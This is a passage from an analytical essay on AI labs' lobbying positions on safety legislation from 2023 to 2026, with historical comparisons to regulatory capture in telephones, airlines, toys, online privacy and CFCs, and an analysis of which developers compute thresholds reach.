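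This retreat is hard to explain if OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors. Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, so the company had more reason to want a barrier to entry than in 2023. Perhaps Altman changed his mind about the danger, or perhaps licensing was easy to propose when Congress was unlikely to act on it. The politics had also changed. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported harmful regulation.

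### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first American bill to seriously test the labs' support for regulation. It required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, which California's attorney general would enforce. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would also have required outside audits from 2028 and let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of which models the bill covered.

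OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, although Congress was not close to passing any.

Anthropic took a middle position. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support the bill if the legislature replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with "a deterrence model". Under pre-harm enforcement, the state can act against a developer with poor precautions before anything goes wrong. Under deterrence, the developer chooses its own precautions, and if a disaster follows, a court considers how good they were when deciding what the developer owes. Deterrence is more flexible but works poorly for catastrophes, because a company that causes one may be unable to pay for the damage.

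The legislature gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. It dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, though the bill still let another state agency set binding requirements for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks" but listed its remaining concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

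Critics can see this as diluting the bill and then giving it lukewarm praise. Amodei gave his side in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He wrote that the original bill could never have become law, because every large AI company hated it and the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was neutral. He said he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions himself and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He also said that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. He read public choice economics to test the charge of regulatory capture, and concluded that capture was real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense.

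Amodei wrote this two years later, in answer to critics, so his account is not neutral. But Anthropic sent the August letter at the time, and it put the company at odds with OpenAI, Google and Meta. A company that only wanted to weaken the bill might well have sent the July letter. Such a company would have had less reason to send the August one, since it could have accepted the amendments and stayed silent.

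### The moratorium and the transparency laws of 2025

In 2025 the main dispute was over a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of that year, most of them in the states. In March, OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House for federal law to override state rules on AI. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

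Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard instead, which would make developers disclose how they test their models and limit the risks. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily. The standard would therefore have required little new from the three leading labs, though it might have helped by stopping them from quietly dropping their policies later. A company's support for a rule it already follows is weak evidence that it would accept one that demanded more of it.

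California then passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state senate had approved it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Amodei says in his December post that Anthropic had earlier drafted something stronger, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. He argues that SB 53 made it possible to push for tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and for the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

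New York's RAISE Act had a similar purpose, but its first version was harsher. In June 2025 Clark said that Anthropic had no official position, but he criticised the bill as too broad and said it could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsors replied that they had written it to exempt small companies. A lab trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to object that a bill might hurt them, but a large company that dislikes a bill may also find this a convenient objection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating lower fines and terms closer to California's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support. OpenAI's support seems inconsistent with its president's donation to the super PAC that campaigned against Bores, one of the law's authors.

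In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, and Meta refused. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting duties that the AI Act imposes anyway, and signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies. Signing is therefore weak evidence that the labs wanted those duties.

In 2026 the Massachusetts senate considered making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with the other two companies over the proposal. All three can easily pay for evaluations, so if the bill mainly burdened smaller competitors, OpenAI and Google would have had as much reason as Anthropic to want it. Anthropic might still hope to gain an advantage over its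 large rivals by doing better in the evaluations. That motive would be less sinister than the one critics usually allege, because the rivals could respond by making their models safer.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Opposed the ten-year moratorium | Asked for federal law to override state rules | Senate removed the moratorium |
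| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | In use |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for other commitments to count as compliance | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Criticised the first version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Became law in weaker form |
| Massachusetts evaluation bill (2026) | Split from OpenAI and Google | Split from Anthropic | Proposed in the state senate |

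### Testing with the power to block a release

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right goal when nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He argued that laws written too early tend to require pointless work and miss the real risks. He had seen this at Anthropic, where a rigid list of safety requirements could use up 95 percent of the company's compliance effort on things that turned out to matter little. He said Claude Mythos Preview had changed his mind about timing because it proved that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

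He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, as his model. His proposal would work as follows:

1. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power must undergo testing by a qualified third party.
2. The testers assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
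3. The tester is either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
4. If the results show unacceptable risks, the government can block the model or deter its release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

Unlike the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, which would have made developers wait for government approval, this proposal would have let them release a model after testing unless the government blocked it. It would still have restrained Anthropic, because a threshold based on computing power applies to the leading labs first. Amodei later claimed that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing backed by a power to block releases. That claim leaves out Altman's proposal, though OpenAI had long since dropped it.

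OpenAI was moving in the other direction. In early June Altman was planning to tell lawmakers that developers should not need government approval to release a model. The next month he said OpenAI had made "many changes" while discussing GPT-5.6 with the Trump administration before its wide release, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). So the company cooperated with a review while opposing a legal requirement for approval. In September OpenAI called for US-led standards, which could mean strict regulation or very little, depending on what happens to a model that fails them.

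In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support the bill.

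This is one of the few documented cases of a lab's warning influencing a federal bill, and it doesn't fit the usual accusation. The warning helped win a Democrat's support for new duties on the large labs, but it also brought the industry closer to the national override of state laws it had failed to get in 2025.

### The bill that leaked from Anthropic

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the draft represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

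Merchant criticised this draft's high bar for blocking a model. The model had to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

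The thresholds in Anthropic's draft match those in California's SB 53. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, which keeps the disclosure requirement manageable. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act, which would make its blocking power hard to use.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs' models. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

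The draft angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

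The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. According to Hashim, the overridden laws would have included SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. The FRONTIER Act, as it then stood, would have overridden them too. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, such as stronger provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

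### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his reply. Cimino said that several congressional offices had received the draft because policymakers wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in legal language. He also said that it did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law, which he called "not precise enough", so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down a model.

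He compared the court process for blocking a model to the way the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The power to block a model could be abused, he said, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody could use the power. He added that the government would keep its national security powers and export controls, and said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

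Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He pointed out that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, as it had done in June when it used export controls against Anthropic. He disliked that improvised approach and thought a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be much better.

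That June episode may explain the draft better than any plan to hurt competitors. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the protection would have covered every frontier lab, including any that Anthropic considers reckless.

In the December post, Amodei defended the use of courts. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless about what it approves, while one that has to justify its decisions to a court becomes more rigorous, so a law that sounds lenient can be strict in practice. This is a reasonable case for judicial review, but it does not justify the draft's particular terms, because a court can review an agency's decision without ignoring the agency's expertise or waiting for danger to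 become imminent.

Amodei also admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that its override of state law was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to get a law passed. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. If Amodei is right, the company was careless, but a member of Congress could still have introduced the text as written.

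The October draft clearly differed from what Amodei had publicly proposed in June, though he insisted that Anthropic lobbies for exactly what it proposes in public. He had wanted the government either to test models itself or to authorise and inspect private testers who followed set standards. The draft let testers certify themselves and set no standards.

### Where the labs stood in December 2026

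In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. In the December post, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit these principles, or propose changes to them. He added that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, which reversed the most criticised part of the October draft in less than two months.

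Amodei did not name any pending federal bill that Anthropic would support. Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act so it would no longer override stronger state laws, which removed one possible objection. Amodei expected the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and said he would be personally involved, so his promise will be easy to check.

### How well each account fits each company

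**Anthropic.** The sincerity account fits most of Anthropic's record on state laws. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support when the other large companies opposed it, fought the moratorium, and backed tougher bills after SB 53 had passed. It has moved towards stricter rules as it has grown richer, while OpenAI has moved away from them. The weakening account better explains Anthropic's July 2024 request to remove pre-harm enforcement and, above all, its October 2026 draft. The shut-out account explains little of its record on these bills, since it has supported exemptions for smaller developers and nothing in its draft singled out open-weight models. Testing requirements could still hurt developers of such models, whatever Anthropic intends.

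OpenAI's record best fits the view that labs try to weaken regulation. The company has often supported regulation in general, but it sought lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act, opposed California's SB 1047, asked for federal law to override state rules, and wanted California to count other commitments as compliance. Its support for the final RAISE Act in New York and its signature on the EU code are exceptions, though neither required much of it. Only its 2023 licensing proposal, which it later abandoned, fits well with the view that labs use regulation to shut out competitors.

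Google's record is similar to OpenAI's. It opposed SB 1047, asked for federal law to override state rules and disagreed with Anthropic about the Massachusetts bill. Its lobbying on open-source software in Europe is evidence against the theory that labs seek regulation to shut out competitors. Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded testing body might be the start of a change, but Google has yet to back a comparable bill that other large companies oppose.

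Meta's leaders, unlike Altman and Hassabis, did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but it took the same side as OpenAI and Google on SB 1047. The commercial interests that large developers share seem to predict OpenAI's and Google's positions on costly bills better than their leaders' warnings do.

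## How rules backed by leading firms worked out in other industries

The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show which companies will gain from them in the long run. Both sides of the AI dispute draw on the longer records of older industries. Erickson warned in The Alpena News that the labs could capture a regulator as the airlines captured theirs, while Amodei wants to model AI regulation on a different airline regulator. Leading companies in telephones, airlines, toys, social media and chemicals have all supported regulation at some point, with results ranging from a national monopoly to the recovery of the ozone layer.

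### AT&T and the telephone monopoly

The Bell System, made up of AT&T and the local companies it controlled, had 95 percent of the American telephone market in 1894. Then Bell's patents ran out and thousands of independent companies entered the market. By 1907 Bell's share had fallen to 49 percent, and its reported return on investment had fallen from 46 percent to 8 percent (Pai, 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). Theodore Vail became AT&T's president that year and dropped the company's long opposition to regulation.

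Vail openly said what he wanted in return. *The Telephone, Political Entrepreneurship, and Theodore M. Vail*, from the libertarian outlet Mises Wire, reprints long passages from his annual reports. In 1910 he wrote that aggressive competition and regulation "are inconsistent with each other". He argued that a regulated company serving everyone deserved "state protection" from rivals that served only the profitable customers.

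The public purpose behind this was convenience more than fear. Hundreds of towns had two telephone systems that did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach every customer had to pay for two telephones. AT&T promised to end that with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Vail himself feared government ownership. Britain nationalised its telephones in 1911, and Vail told his shareholders that wise regulation would remove the case for doing the same in America.

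AT&T was meanwhile buying up its rivals, and the Justice Department threatened to sue. On 19 December 1913, Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, settled the dispute with a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies, and to let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

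AT&T's promises did less for competition than they seemed to. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, the offer to connect independent companies covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart and added ten cents to the price of every call. Customers of independent companies could call customers of AT&T's Bell System but could not receive calls from them. From 1917 the Justice Department let AT&T buy an independent system if it sold the same number of telephones elsewhere, so the companies swapped territory until each had towns to itself. In 1921 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to approve mergers, and the commission approved 271 of 274 requests by 1934. By 1939 Bell had 83 percent of the country's telephones.

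Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, called this regulatory capture in action. Janson and Yoo (2013) give a different account in *The Wires Go to War*, showing that the Commitment did restrain Bell for a time, as its purchases fell sharply for about three years. The independents themselves then asked for the territory swaps, because they had already wired the places Bell had neglected and did not want an expensive fight for the rest. They also backed the 1921 law. Before it passed, the federal government had run the whole telephone system for a year from August 1918, and Postmaster General Albert Burleson had used his control to push competing companies to merge.

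Customers also played a part in the end of telephone competition. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo, New York, was one of the most capable defenders of competition. By 1916 he was losing subscribers to Bell's larger exchange, although he had advertised his lower rates and installed automatic switching. In nearby Jamestown, where his exchange was larger than Bell's, he was gaining them. He concluded that people wanted a single system and asked the Attorney General to allow a merger. Bell took over Buffalo, and the independents took over Rochester and Jamestown. Some customers objected, including a Buffalo telegraph company that said its telephone bill would triple.

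Janson and Yoo doubt that the pull of the larger network explains the national monopoly, since the independents together had more subscribers than Bell in 1907. But Hubbell's experience suggests that this pull mattered in some cities. Bell had also been winning by ordinary commercial means. At the start of 1907, 14 percent of the independents' telephones could connect to Bell's lines. After Vail offered easier terms, the share rose to 67 percent by the start of 1914, before the Commitment could have had much effect.

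AT&T's history therefore strongly supports the view that a leading company may want regulation to protect it from competition. It gives less support to the claim that regulation alone gave AT&T its monopoly, because Vail's rivals, many of his customers and the Postmaster General also came to want the single system he asked for and got.

### The airlines and their two regulators

Airlines are a clearer case. In the 1930s, airline executives and policymakers feared "destructive competition", in which too many small companies would ruin each other, and they wanted a strong aviation industry for national defence. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, write that the industry won protective regulation from Congress in 1938. The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and it gave existing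 airlines the right to keep their routes.

The Civil Aeronautics Board never let a new company join the trunk carriers, the airlines that flew the main routes between states. Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, counted 79 applications since 1950, often from companies offering lower fares. The Board had granted none, though passenger traffic had grown to more than 240 times its 1938 level. Even an established airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm that competitor. In 1958, one or two airlines carried at least 90 percent of the traffic on 80 of the 100 busiest routes.

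The Board had no power over flights within a single state, so we can estimate what its regulation cost passengers by comparing regulated and unregulated fares. In the mid-1960s an unregulated airline flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco for $11.43, while the lowest fare between Boston and Washington, a trip only 59 miles longer, was $24.65. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, concluded that the Board allowed fares as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The comparison somewhat favors the unregulated airlines because, as Ascik noted, they mostly flew busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns.

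The airlines did not grow rich from these fares. They could not compete on price, so they competed by scheduling more flights, and by the early 1970s the average plane was more than half empty. Ascik ranked airlines last among America's thirty largest industries for return on investment. The Board sometimes raised fares to help them, but they responded by adding more flights, which raised their costs again. Some of the money went to employees, whose wages were perhaps 10 to 15 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. So a rule can keep out every newcomer and still earn the protected companies little, if they keep spending heavily to compete with each other. Critics of the AI labs need to show that the labs would not lose their gains in the same way.

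Congress freed fares and routes in 1978, over opposition from parts of the industry, and 47 new airlines had joined the older ones by 1984. Most of them soon failed or sold out to a competitor. The record on fares is less clear than people on either side usually admit, as Borenstein and Rose's figures show:

| Period | Yearly change in real fares per mile | Yearly growth in passenger miles |
|---|---|---|
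| 1968–1978 (mostly regulated) | −2.1% | 7.6% |
| 1978–1988 | −2.0% | 6.1% |
| 1988–2011 | −1.9% | 2.4% |

Fares had been falling just as fast before deregulation, so the later fall alone does not prove that deregulation lowered them. A better test compares actual fares with the Board's old fare-setting formula, which the government has kept up to date. In 2011 actual fares were 26 percent below the formula, a saving of about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumes that planes fly 55 percent full, and in 2011 they were 83 percent full. Borenstein and Rose calculate that adjusting for this would eliminate the whole saving. That adjustment may go too far, since price competition could be expected to fill more seats. California's unregulated airlines filled more than 71 percent of their seats in the early 1960s, far more than the trunk carriers did.

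The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated the safety of aircraft and pilots separately from economic regulation, and Congress never deregulated safety. The law that opened the market, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-504* (1978), told the Board to treat safety as "the highest priority in air commerce." The 47 newcomers entered even though they all had to meet federal safety standards. Borenstein and Rose find little evidence that economic regulation and safety regulation affected each other much.

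Erickson's warning is therefore about a different kind of power from the one Amodei proposed in June 2026. The Board decided whether the country needed another airline, while the FAA checks whether an airline's planes and crews are safe, regardless of how many other airlines there are. Amodei's proposal resembles the FAA's approach because it would let a government block a model only for being dangerous. That is an important protection for newcomers, though it would not help a company that could not afford the tests.

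### Toys

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled more than two million toys because their paint contained lead, which damages children's brains. Other companies had similar recalls. Parents were frightened, and the big companies wanted to regain their trust. That September the Toy Industry Association, whose members included Mattel and its rival Hasbro, asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory.

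Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by huge majorities in July 2008, and the president signed it in August. It cut the permitted lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. It also required makers of children's products, from Mattel to people who carved wooden trains in a garage, to have their products tested by an outside laboratory.

Testing a toy design costs about the same whether it sells a hundred copies or a hundred thousand. A hypothetical $1,000 set of tests would add $10 to the price of each toy in the first case and one cent in the second. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 and blamed the cost of testing. American craft workers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for relief.

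The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if regulators were satisfied that the company could not improperly pressure the testers. The Associated Press reported in August 2009 that regulators had approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Two months earlier, Mattel had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty over the lead paint. Mattel, whose recalls had done the most to bring about the law, could therefore test its own toys, while small companies with no record of harming anyone had to pay outside laboratories. Any company could apply for the same permission, but only a large one would have its own laboratory.

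Regulators postponed much of the testing requirement, and in 2011 Congress amended the law. Companies with yearly sales of $1 million or less can now register as small-batch makers and skip some outside tests for products they make in runs of 7,500 or fewer. They still have to meet the same lead limits and have an outside laboratory test their paint.

It is hard to say how much Mattel gained. Most of the evidence that small makers suffered comes from their own testimony and news reports, and the recession would have reduced the number of new toys anyway. The evidence about Mattel's intent is also mixed. Mattel had an obvious reason to want testing even without small competitors, because frightened parents were not buying its toys. But the law had the same effect on small makers whatever Mattel intended, and Congress could have included the 2011 exemption in the original 2008 law.

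### Online privacy

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told US senators that he was open to regulation, and that a company as large as his could comply with rules that a start-up would find difficult. Altman told senators much the same about AI licences five years later. In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that more countries should adopt privacy laws like Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

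But Facebook and other technology companies lobbied to soften the GDPR between 2012, when the European Commission proposed it, and 2016, when the EU adopted it. Zuckerberg recommended it to other countries only after Facebook had paid to comply with it. The GDPR is therefore a useful test of whether a strict rule helps the largest companies even when they did not want it.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines how the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, affected websites' use of outside vendors. Most websites rely on such vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and many of the vendors collect personal data. The economists recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for EU visitors before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. A week after it took effect, the websites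 were using 15 percent fewer vendors.

Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. As a result, a standard measure of market concentration, which rises as large companies' shares grow, rose 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook. A plausible reason is that websites can be held responsible for what their vendors do with visitors' data, so cautious owners prefer well-known companies with large legal departments.

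The law had that effect without an expensive test or a friendly regulator, because it made customers more cautious and they chose the leading firms. If companies that buy AI models become liable for what the models do, they might also prefer the best-known labs.

By the end of 2018, however, websites were using about as many vendors as before, and concentration had returned to roughly its earlier level. The effect persisted only in advertising, which privacy regulators watched most closely. Websites may have concluded that regulators would rarely punish them, in which case stricter enforcement would have helped the leaders for longer.

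Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect on apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear. They also found that the number of new apps fell by half in the months after the law took effect.

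Losing apps that nobody used does no harm, but developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so launching fewer apps also produces fewer successful ones. Using a model of how people choose apps, the four economists estimated that in the long run the GDPR would reduce both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. That estimate excludes any benefit to people from better privacy. The study also had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, so other changes in Google's store during those years could explain part of the fall.

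The two studies are the best measurements we have of a modern technology law's effect on competition. They support the critics' claim that compliance can drive out small companies and deter new ones, but they provide no evidence that large companies arranged it. The GDPR excuses companies with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they process personal data regularly, as nearly every app developer does.

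### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans used these chemicals. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if the evidence became convincing. For the next decade, it argued that the evidence was still too weak.

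DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs in 1986. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 a large scientific review confirmed that the ozone layer was already thinning, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides on CFCs. They were cheap, brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and faced growing restrictions in the United States. The substitutes cost several times as much, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal. An international agreement would create a market for the substitutes and bind DuPont's European competitors. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made this argument in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator,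 recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that some Europeans suspected the United States of using an environmental scare as cover for helping its chemical companies.

The Europeans may have been partly right about the motive, but the danger was real either way, and dismissing the warnings because DuPont stood to profit would have been a serious mistake. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals the protocol covers. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

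Some existing producers did gain at their customers' expense. The American government divided the right to make the remaining CFCs among companies according to their 1986 production. This kept out newcomers and raised the price, though a tax on CFCs that Congress introduced from 1990 took back part of the windfall. But the quotas protected a product that was being phased out, and in the market for substitutes DuPont had to compete with other large companies, such as Britain's ICI. The protocol also gave developing countries ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it.

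### Which features protect the leaders

Established firms kept their advantage longest where officials controlled who could enter the market. The airlines kept theirs for forty years, and in that time no newcomer could overcome it by being cheaper or better. The Board's procedure was especially hard on newcomers because they had to prove that the public needed another airline, and the Board counted harm to an existing airline against their application. An equivalent AI law would let a regulator refuse a safe model because there were already enough models, or allow established labs to object to a newcomer on commercial grounds.

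Fixed costs gave leading firms a weaker advantage, which lawmakers could also reverse more easily. Congress took three years to relieve the smallest toy makers, but it could do so without allowing more lead in toys. Exemptions work only if the companies that need them qualify, and they don't help companies that lose business because customers are nervous, as small advertising vendors did under the GDPR.

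Leading companies also gain when they design or carry out the tests themselves. Mattel's permission to do its own testing was, on paper, open to every company. AT&T similarly wrote the terms on which its rivals could connect to its network. The leading AI labs would have the same advantage if lawmakers adopted the tests these labs already run. Paying independent scientists to design the tests and letting small companies use public testing facilities would each reduce that advantage.

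The Montreal Protocol and the FAA's rules protected the public without deciding which companies could compete, because they set requirements for the product and let any company that met them sell it. The protocol also placed a heavy burden on DuPont, which supported it and sold more CFCs than any other company, and it gave latecomers more time to comply. No one had to establish DuPont's true motives to design the rules this way.

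These lessons come from a handful of industries that differ in many ways besides their rules, and the cases are famous because of how they turned out. Economists still write about the Civil Aeronautics Board because it protected the airlines so thoroughly, and environmentalists tell the story of DuPont because it ended well. People who cite such cases often have a policy to promote. Pai used AT&T's history to argue against new telecommunications rules, and Dickinson, who wants fewer technology laws, lists panics over novels, comic books, films and video games.

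If leading companies had supported 200 new rules over a century and 20 of those rules had shut out competitors, capture would have happened one time in ten. Readers of an accurate book about only those 20 would think capture was nearly certain. These figures are invented, and the true proportion could be much higher. To estimate it, researchers would have to list every rule that leading companies supported in some period, including the forgotten ones, and find out what happened to the companies' competitors.

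## Whether AI safety rules burden small developers and open models

The GDPR and the American toy law hurt small companies because they applied to almost everyone in the market. The thresholds in the AI safety laws passed by American states exempt all but a very few developers.

### Whom the rules reach

The usual computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. A 10²⁶ run would therefore take one chip about 70 million hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments.

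| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Rough number of those developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | All developers of covered models | Probably none in 2024 |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Around ten |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | Around ten |
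| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, presumed to pose "systemic risk" | All developers of covered models | A dozen or more |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced in July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending over $10 billion in three years | Around five |

The counts are rough because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American leaders, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other developers of frontier models. All six earn far more than $500 million. Amazon, SpaceX's AI division and the largest Chinese companies bring the total to around ten.

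SB 53 requires little of a small company that crosses the computing threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires any such developer to report serious safety incidents and to publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a full safety plan and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The revenue test includes the revenue of companies under common control, so Google could not avoid it by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

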